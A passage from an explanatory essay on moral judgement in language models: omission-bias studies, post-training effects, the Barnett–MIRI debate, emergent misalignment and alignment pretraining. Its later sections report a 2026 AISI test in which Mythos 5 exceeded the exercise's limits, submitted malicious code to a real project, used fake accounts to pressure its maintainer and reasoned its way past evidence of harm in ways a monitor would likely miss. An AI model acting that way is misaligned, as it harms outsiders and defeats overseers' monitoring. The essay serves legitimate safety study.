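I'm also not sure that omission bias is always a fault. Many people believe that causing harm carries a responsibility that merely allowing it doesn't, and a person with that view could refuse both to send the report and to withdraw it once it was sent. Answering "no" to both "Should she report him?" and "Should she keep quiet?" is much harder to defend, because she has to do one or the other.

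### Small edits and familiar phrases

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of omission bias on newer models, giving 13 models 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. He is waiting for your word in one version, and in the other he will go ahead unless you stop him. The researchers counted omission bias when a model answered "no" both times, leaving the deer to suffer in the first version and to die in the second.

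The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%. Larger models did better than smaller ones in all three families where the researchers could compare them. Llama 3.1's rate fell from 49% with 8 billion parameters to 11% with 70 billion.

These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues asked a model to answer as a follower of each of five moral theories, and kept only the scenarios where the theories clearly favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models in the main test averaged 30% on these scenarios and 17% on a random sample from the full pool.

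The test also can't distinguish omission bias from a habit of answering "no", because "no" means doing nothing in both versions. The last two rows of the interviewer table have the same answers to the first and third questions. Some of what Lee and colleagues measured may therefore be the bias toward "no" that Cheung and colleagues found.

Even smaller changes can affect the answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' choices were highly sensitive to changes as simple as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views didn't hold up. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 2,939 dilemmas, surface edits such as a change in the weather flipped 7.5% of verdicts, and changes in the point of view flipped 24.3%. Some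 of the 7.5% may be random, since a model can answer the same question differently twice. Not every flip caused by a change in point of view is a mistake, since a new narrator may give a reader reason to trust different parts of the story.

Familiar content can also affect a model's moral judgements. Some researchers test models with prompts that begin "You know the Trolley Problem", the dilemma about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) warns that naming the dilemma may trigger a trained default answer without the model weighing one life against five.

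Some evidence from inside models suggests that their moral judgements are sensitive to wording. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined features that affect how a model completes phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". In 14 small and medium-sized models, these features responded mostly to the word "morally" and much less to what the phrase was about. The models did represent whether a phrase concerned morality or, say, etiquette, but removing the direction for that distinction weakened the moral verdict by only a few per cent.

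### Do models make the same moral mistakes?

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found consistent moral preferences across 15 models, and these preferences differed from the views of both the general public and scholars. Lee and colleagues found some omission bias in all 13 models they tested. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how people and models assign blame to driverless cars, and found at least one bias that both share.

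But a shared preference isn't necessarily a shared error. Researchers could check models' judgements of everyday norms against the average of people's ratings because that average was defined as the right answer, but a survey can't determine whether the interviewer should report her colleague.

Even if models do share errors, those errors may not come from the text. Developers post-train their models in similar ways, and some train on the output of other companies' models. The ninefold difference in omission bias between GPT-4o and Gemma 3 12B suggests that something other than their shared training text matters a good deal.

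### Text or later training

To find out where the biases came from, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one with only pretraining, a chatbot, and Centaur, which had further training on data from psychology experiments. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that only the chatbot showed strong omission bias and a strong tendency to answer "no". Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour.

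The base model's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because base models often handle questionnaires badly and random answers would show neither bias. Centaur's result is more informative, because Centaur had been trained to answer this kind of question and still showed neither bias. So further training doesn't always produce the biases, and something about chatbot training probably does. But all three versions belong to one model family, so the pattern may not hold for others.

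Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two collections of example instructions and answers, using three random seeds for each pairing. They then scored every trained model on 32 biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, and treated the 32 scores as coordinates.

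The biases do not seem to have come mainly from the examples, because models that shared a base model ended up closer together than models trained on the same examples. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and those with different bases were 1.33 apart. Models trained on the same examples were 1.24 apart, and those trained on different examples were 1.28 apart. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

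Post-training may bring out a bias whose direction pretraining has largely determined. Before post-training, T5 and OLMo both scored close to zero on a form of belief bias. Afterwards, the published version of T5 scored 0.50 and that of OLMo scored −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the two models' post-training examples, most versions of each model kept the same direction of bias as before.

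The two studies are therefore compatible. A base model may carry a tendency that hardly affects its answers until post-training strengthens it. The studies also differ in subject and training method. Itzhak and colleagues looked mostly at biases outside morality, and they trained their models only to imitate example answers. Llama's developers also used human preferences to shape the chatbot, which could add biases that imitation doesn't. Itzhak and colleagues also used a method that trains relatively few parameters, so pretraining may have had more influence on their models than it would on a commercial chatbot.

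The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Models' moral judgement, like their reasoning, seems to be sensitive to wording, but the best-measured moral biases probably owe much of their strength to training that came after the model had read the text.

### Ratings instead of proofs

Post-training can also reduce faults, and often does in mathematics and programming. If half of the internet made the same mistake in algebra, a model might learn it in pretraining, but a proof checker used in post-training would reject every proof that relied on it, no matter how many people found the proof convincing.

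Moral judgement has no such check. The training signal comes mostly from ratings by people, or by AI raters that learned from similar text and ratings. If the raters share the model's fault, they will reward it, and adding more raters with the same fault won't help.

Ratings can even turn a slight lean into a strong habit. Suppose people compare two pieces of advice for the interviewer, one cautious and one recommending action, and 60% prefer the cautious one. A reward model usually learns scores by the same Bradley–Terry formula, so it gives the cautious answer a lead of d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In a standard form of training by reward, a penalty with weight λ keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, and the best policy satisfies

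new odds = old odds × exp(d / λ)

If the model first gave each piece of advice half the time and λ is 0.1, the odds that it recommends caution become about 58 to 1, or 98% of the time, although four in ten raters preferred action. This could explain why models show more omission bias than people, but Cheung and colleagues didn't test it.

People can check some of the beliefs behind a moral judgment against the facts. If a model advises the interviewer to report her colleague because the company protects people who complain, someone can find out whether the company does. But no test can determine how much risk to her career she should accept to be fair to the candidates.

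### What could stand in for a proof checker

Consistency is the most promising substitute, because researchers can test it without agreeing on the right answer. They can ask the interviewer's question in all three forms and penalise a model whose answers conflict. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue for judging models by consistency and reasonableness instead of by a supposed ground truth. Maier similarly recommends methods from cognitive psychology, since rating answers one at a time doesn't reveal contradictions between them.

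This could remove the habit of answering "no". But a model that always sided with the colleague would pass the same test, so consistency doesn't show whether a moral outlook is good. A proof checker, by contrast, rejects an invalid proof even if the model would repeat it every time.

Deliberation is another possibility. When Lee and colleagues told eight models to think step by step, the average rate of omission bias fell from 30% to 14%. Only half of that drop came from answers becoming consistent, while the rest came from models making the opposite error and recommending action in both versions. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the general point in the title of a commentary, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

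The models' omission bias also depended on how they deliberated. It fell to 21% when they stated a moral principle before answering, but rose to 40% when they gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, and to 57% when they gave one and then imagined the situation with the default reversed. Lee and colleagues suggest that models rationalise an answer they have given early. The last instruction was also complicated, so it may have confused some models. Either way, more reasoning doesn't reliably correct a moral judgement, partly because the reasoning draws on the same training.

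Experts could review the reasoning itself. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) tests how a model reasons about a moral problem, since the test can't rely on an objectively correct answer. Reviewers may notice a missing consideration or a step that doesn't follow. But in the experiment by Kilov and colleagues, professional philosophers did no better than other people on any of the five tasks. The judges weren't philosophers, so expertise may not help with such stories, or ordinary judges may be unable to recognise it. If they can't recognise it, ratings from the public won't teach a model what the experts know. Experts also disagree about hard cases, and a developer then has to choose which to believe.

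### Measuring both in the same models

No study seems to have measured both faults in reasoning and the matching faults in moral judgement in the same models. Itzhak and colleagues came closest, since their 32 biases included stereotyping and belief bias in logic, but they compared models on all the biases together and didn't test moral dilemmas.

A suitable study would use models with public training text and test them after each stage of training. It would pair logic problems with moral dilemmas. In both, it would vary how often similar cases appear in the training text, how familiar the content is, and irrelevant details of wording. If the faults have a common source, the models whose answers to the logic problems change most with wording should also change their moral verdicts most.

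Larger models tend to do better at both logic and moral judgement, so a correlation between the two wouldn't be enough to show that their faults are linked. Researchers would also have to train a model on logic problems with a verifiable reward until the believability of a conclusion no longer affected its answers, then check whether its moral verdicts had become steadier too. If they had, developers could correct some moral faults by training models on problems with checkable answers. If only the logic improved, moral judgement would need its own remedy, even if both faults were learned from the same text.

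## From knowing human values to acting on them

A model could give consistent, sensible moral judgments and still not act on them. People often do this. A job candidate may know why it is wrong to lie about having a degree, explain it well to her son, and still claim one on her application. Reading more about honesty wouldn't change what she does, because she already knows what honesty requires.

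Since GPT-4 appeared in 2023, researchers have argued about whether models' extensive knowledge of human values is a reason to be more hopeful about how AI will behave.

### What Barnett argued

The researcher Matthew Barnett made the best-known case for hope in 2023. He directed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. His argument was less crude than people often remember. He agreed that people at MIRI had always expected a very advanced AI to understand human values, and he didn't claim that any of them had predicted AIs would fail to.

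Barnett's claim was about something between understanding human values and caring about them. An AI might understand what people value but lie about it or stay silent, and then its knowledge would be no use to anyone else. People need a judge they can consult, one that tells good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person does and gives its verdicts openly. Barnett thought MIRI had said such a judge would be hard to build, separately from the difficulty of getting an AI to act on its verdicts. He thought GPT-4 was well on the way to being one.

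Barnett pointed to MIRI's stories as evidence of what it had expected. In one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from the middle of it, but doesn't specify that she should arrive alive and unburned. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares described the broom from the film *Fantasia*, which fills a cauldron as instructed and floods the room, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. GPT-4 rarely misses the point of a request in this way. Barnett added that this didn't show that GPT-4 cared about the people involved.

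### Predicting values and having them

Yudkowsky replied that the stories were about how much detail has to get into a machine's preferences, not whether a machine could work out what people want. He distinguished sharply between a machine's preferences and its predictions. A system can predict which answers people will approve of without having the same preferences. He also doubted that everyday morality should govern a very powerful system. He would rather give it aims that people don't hold as values in ordinary life, such as accepting correction and having little impact on the world.

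Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, explained why preferences might be harder to get right than beliefs. A model that believed job interviews last five minutes would mispredict transcripts and diaries, so training would push it towards the truth. Training wouldn't correct a willingness to deceive candidates in the same way, because that willingness wouldn't make the model's predictions worse. General competence therefore brings accurate beliefs, but not necessarily good values.

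Another participant in the debate objected that developers decide what training rewards, so they can penalise bad conduct just as heavily as false belief. Bensinger answered with the example of a system that wants something unrelated, such as to calculate digits of pi, and believes that pleasing its developers will help it do that. It would earn the same rewards as a system that shared the developers' values, so the rewards couldn't favour one over the other. The problem resembles the difficulty of inferring a person's values from their behaviour, except that the developers also shape the behaviour they observe.

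Soares thought that choosing something worth aiming for was less than a fifth of the problem, and that Barnett had misjudged even that part. He argued that answering moral questions as well as an ordinary person isn't enough, because a powerful system would push far beyond the cases people can easily judge, and could look for outcomes that seem good to people but aren't.

Barnett replied that the old stories had implied a lower standard, roughly the judgement of the person making the wish. He asked Soares to name a kind of moral reflection that people could do and models still couldn't do by 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what a superintelligent machine should do. He wanted to see whether it would propose an indirect answer, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they understood more. He thought even this would only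 loosely test the ability that mattered.

Much of the exchange was about who had said what, and the quotations don't settle that. The two sides were closer on the substance than they sounded. Barnett claimed progress on one part of the problem, and MIRI said most of the problem lay elsewhere. They did disagree about how useful a human-level judge would be.

### When something searches for the judge's mistakes

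One critic compared Barnett's proposal to a program that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers what is good. Such a program would be short and easy to write, but nobody would call it a solution. Someone else replied that a language model, unlike a stranger on the telephone, can read all the details of a decision and answer at once. That is an advantage, but it doesn't address Soares's worry.

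Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on 999 of every 1,000 harmful plans and mistakes the other for an excellent one. A system that proposes a single harmful plan will almost certainly fail. But if the system generates n harmful plans and keeps whichever the judge likes best, and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

P = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is about 10% for 100 plans, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. Searching among more plans finds more of the judge's rare mistakes, even though the judge is no worse, and a system that understood the judge could find them faster. The same happens on a smaller scale when a company screens applications by keyword and candidates learn which words to include.

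How good a judge has to be depends on how the system uses its verdicts. Suggesting three ways to word a rejection letter doesn't require a very good judge. Reinforcement learning requires a better one, because over many rounds it strengthens whatever the judge scores well.

### One network, many characters

Whether a model cares about the values it can predict depends partly on how it acquires any values at all. Pretraining doesn't obviously give it a single set. The text includes careers advisers, confidence tricksters, saints and bored teenagers, and a model has to predict all of them. We can picture its forecast as a weighted average over the characters who might be writing:

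P(next | text) = Σ_c P(c | text) × P(next | text, c)

Here c is a kind of character. Imagine a novel in which an interviewer asks a woman why she left her last job, and the reader knows she was dismissed. An honest character admits it 90% of the time and a dishonest one 10%. If the story so far makes honesty 70% likely, the chance of an admission is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. If she forged a reference in the previous chapter, making honesty only 5% likely, the chance falls to 14%.

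Making these predictions takes knowledge of what honesty requires and how liars talk. Moral knowledge improves the model's predictions of honest and dishonest characters equally, so it doesn't incline the model towards either.

Post-training then makes one character, the assistant, much more likely than the rest and changes its traits. It builds on the descriptions of AI assistants already in the pretraining text. *Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), uses the term "alignment prior" for the mix of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when told to act as a particular character.

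That mix depends partly on what people have written about machines. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that most examples of chatbots in training text show them behaving well. But expert discussions focus on how easily people can trick chatbots into misbehaving, and writing about future AI focuses on the danger that it will turn against us. So at the start of post-training, a good character and one that only pretends to be good may both look like natural continuations of the "AI assistant" character. Raters who see only good answers can't tell which of the two they are rewarding.

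If we describe what a model writes as the words of a character, we should expect that a little evidence about who the assistant is could change how it behaves in unrelated situations. This description doesn't establish that the network contains separate characters, or that a system trained for months to finish tasks is still playing one.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found an effect of this kind and named it emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When they then asked the model a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, it gave malicious or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans.

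The training seems to have changed the model's behaviour through what the examples implied about the assistant, rather than through the code itself. When the users in the examples asked for flawed code to teach a computer security class, the effect almost disappeared. In those examples, the assistant was helping a teacher rather than betraying a user by hiding flaws in a program they would rely on.

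Some invented numbers show how strong that implication could be. Suppose a malicious assistant hides a flaw in half of its programs, and a well-meaning one accidentally leaves a flaw in 1%. If we start by assuming a 1% chance that the assistant is malicious, one flawed program raises this to 34%, a second raises it to 96%, and 6,000 would leave almost no doubt.

But even on selected questions, the model answered badly only about a fifth of the time, so this explanation must be incomplete. The training examples fit a narrower lesson just as well, that the assistant hides flaws in code but is otherwise normal. The model may have partly learned both lessons.

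Later training can also hide the problem from standard tests without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) took models that had become broadly misaligned after training on flawed code and trained them further on ordinary examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Models trained on more of these examples misbehaved less on standard tests. But they still gave misaligned answers when the instructions at the start of a conversation mentioned coding, even after the largest amount of extra training. The pattern held for two sources of good examples.

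How a model behaves after the narrow training also depends on what it was like before. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared the scores of models' answers before and after such training. On a set of 1,414 ordinary user questions and another of 320 about harm, the earlier and later scores were reliably correlated in 60% to 85% of the misaligned models. The models' activations on a question before the training explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how well they answered it afterwards. So the narrow training seems to work on tendencies the model already had.

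An experiment with artificial data gives weaker support for the same conclusion. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the mix of a model's pretraining data and measured how far misbehaviour trained in one area later spread to others. The rate of spread roughly doubled on the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%, but stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest, whatever the pretraining data contained. These results suggest that earlier exposure to bad answers widens the spread mainly where a model hasn't learned the task well.

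Emergent misalignment gives some support to each side of the Barnett debate. A small amount of training can undo an assistant's good behaviour, which fits MIRI's view that such behaviour may be shallow. But a model could hardly generalise from writing code with hidden flaws to advocating the enslavement of humanity unless it represented the two as related. If it does represent them that way, training on good conduct might generalise just as widely.

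### Stories about AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether it does by changing the text about AI in models' pretraining data. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary text. For the second, a filter removed about 9% of the pretraining data, including almost everything about AI and villains such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial news stories, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs facing high-stakes choices, and the AIs chose badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

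The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles. None were written for the questions drawn from textbooks, so those questions test whether the models applied what they had learned to other situations.

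| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, well above the filter's, and their effect carried over to new situations. Tice and colleagues note that many of these documents show an AI considering the bad action and explaining why it won't take it, whereas the filtered text contained hardly anything about such choices.

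The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker than the mention of self-fulfilling misalignment in the paper's title suggests. Random choice would produce a bad answer 50% of the time, so a rate of 51% may reflect chance more than a tendency to choose badly. The extra bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions. The filtered model's lower scores are better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some damage, although the filter removed neutral and friendly material too.

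All four models then went through the same post-training. When the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose badly on 34% of the article questions, and the one trained on good examples did so on 9%. The model trained on extra bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on examples of bad conduct may make it easier to train a model out of such conduct later. They did find lasting harm when the bad examples came late in training.

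It is hard to know how far this extends. The test questions require a small model to pick one of two answers, so they measure what the model predicts an AI assistant would choose, not what it would do with real tools over several hours. The post-training did not include the kind of reinforcement learning that leading developers use, and the researchers could afford only one run of each model. Training on good examples also did not protect against emergent misalignment.

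### Answering well and acting badly

A security test in July 2026 produced a much more realistic case of a model acting against its own stated judgement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise inside a simulated network, with internet access switched on. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, to accept it. The institute found no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

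Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was a simulated person in the exercise. If it believed that, the incident was a factual mistake and is little evidence about its values. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to separate the model's factual beliefs from its values. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person who was not involved in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

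With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The same gap appeared in five of the six other models in this experiment, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. Its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of the seven models.

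A charitable explanation is that the models may not have reasoned about whether an action would hurt anybody until they were asked. A person absorbed in a difficult puzzle can be careless in the same way. In this experiment, between 43% and 89% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model, contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people. The models that Kilov and colleagues tested had a similar weakness with new, cluttered moral stories.

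But carelessness should produce errors in both directions. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5 used bad arguments more often than less capable models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task.

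Anthropic reached a similar view and regarded the behaviour as severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). In a study of its earlier incidents, Anthropic had already identified two recurring faults: Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

If training models to finish tasks is the cause, Bensinger's argument applies almost literally. A program can check whether a model has solved a hacking puzzle, but that check doesn't penalise the model for deceiving a stranger along the way. The evidence for this cause is indirect, because AISI doesn't know how the companies trained their models.

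### Why newer models did better

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated exercises, each with a chance to attack someone outside the exercise, and tested eight models on them.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
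| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column affects how to interpret the low figures. GPT-5.5 never got as far as delivering an attack, but mostly because it ran into difficulties, so its zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the responses it was getting were made up. Attacking an outsider still broke its instructions, but it may have concluded that nobody could get hurt.

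Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did far better. They were also much more likely to raise the possibility that the exercise was a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of its runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from awareness of being tested. AISI's researchers say only that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to training.

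Separating these explanations would require observing the models in situations they don't take for tests, which becomes harder as they get better at recognising tests. The knowledge that helps a model judge conduct well also helps it work out what its evaluators are looking for.

### What moral knowledge is good for

Moral knowledge is still useful, because it lets developers give instructions in ordinary moral language and expect a model to understand them. The broom in *Fantasia* would have needed a separate rule for every way of doing damage, but a model that knows what deception is can apply "don't deceive outsiders" to fake accounts even if nobody listed them. Mythos 5 ignored its instructions even though it had the concepts needed to understand them.

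A model that already has the concepts should also need less feedback in training. If it represents a million concepts that could guide its conduct, picking one takes about 20 bits of information, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. One rating of two answers supplies at most one bit, so in principle a few dozen well-chosen ratings could select the right concept. Describing human values from scratch would take an enormous number of ratings. This is the most hopeful reading of Barnett's argument, and it answers part of Yudkowsky's point about how much detail has to get into a system's preferences.

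Ratings can't separate concepts that match on every answer the raters see. "What is good for the people affected" and "what raters will approve of" match nearly everywhere. They differ only where the raters are mistaken, and in those cases the ratings favour approval over what is good for the people affected. Raters with more time to check, or better tools, would make fewer of those mistakes.

Training can also strengthen good concepts, and a small amount may be enough. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents only during the last 1% of the base model's training. After post-training, that model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

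Methods that strengthen a model's existing tendencies, good or bad, are riskier. One is consistency training, which rewards a model for giving similar answers to related questions. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tried seven versions of it on 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. The training generally reduced emergent misalignment and cheating on tasks but made flattery worse.

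A model's moral knowledge can also be used to check another model, or a second copy of the same one. If a separate copy of Mythos 5 had reviewed the attack with a few more facts about the maintainer, it would usually have answered that the attack was wrong, and a program could then have blocked the attack. Barnett had this kind of judge in mind, and the system being judged doesn't have to care about the judge's verdicts.

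But the judge needs facts, and they may come from the model it is judging. In the original exercise, nobody had added any facts, and Mythos 5's account described the maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed a similar incident at the company, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A monitor that independently checked whether the maintainer was a real person would be more likely to catch such an incident.
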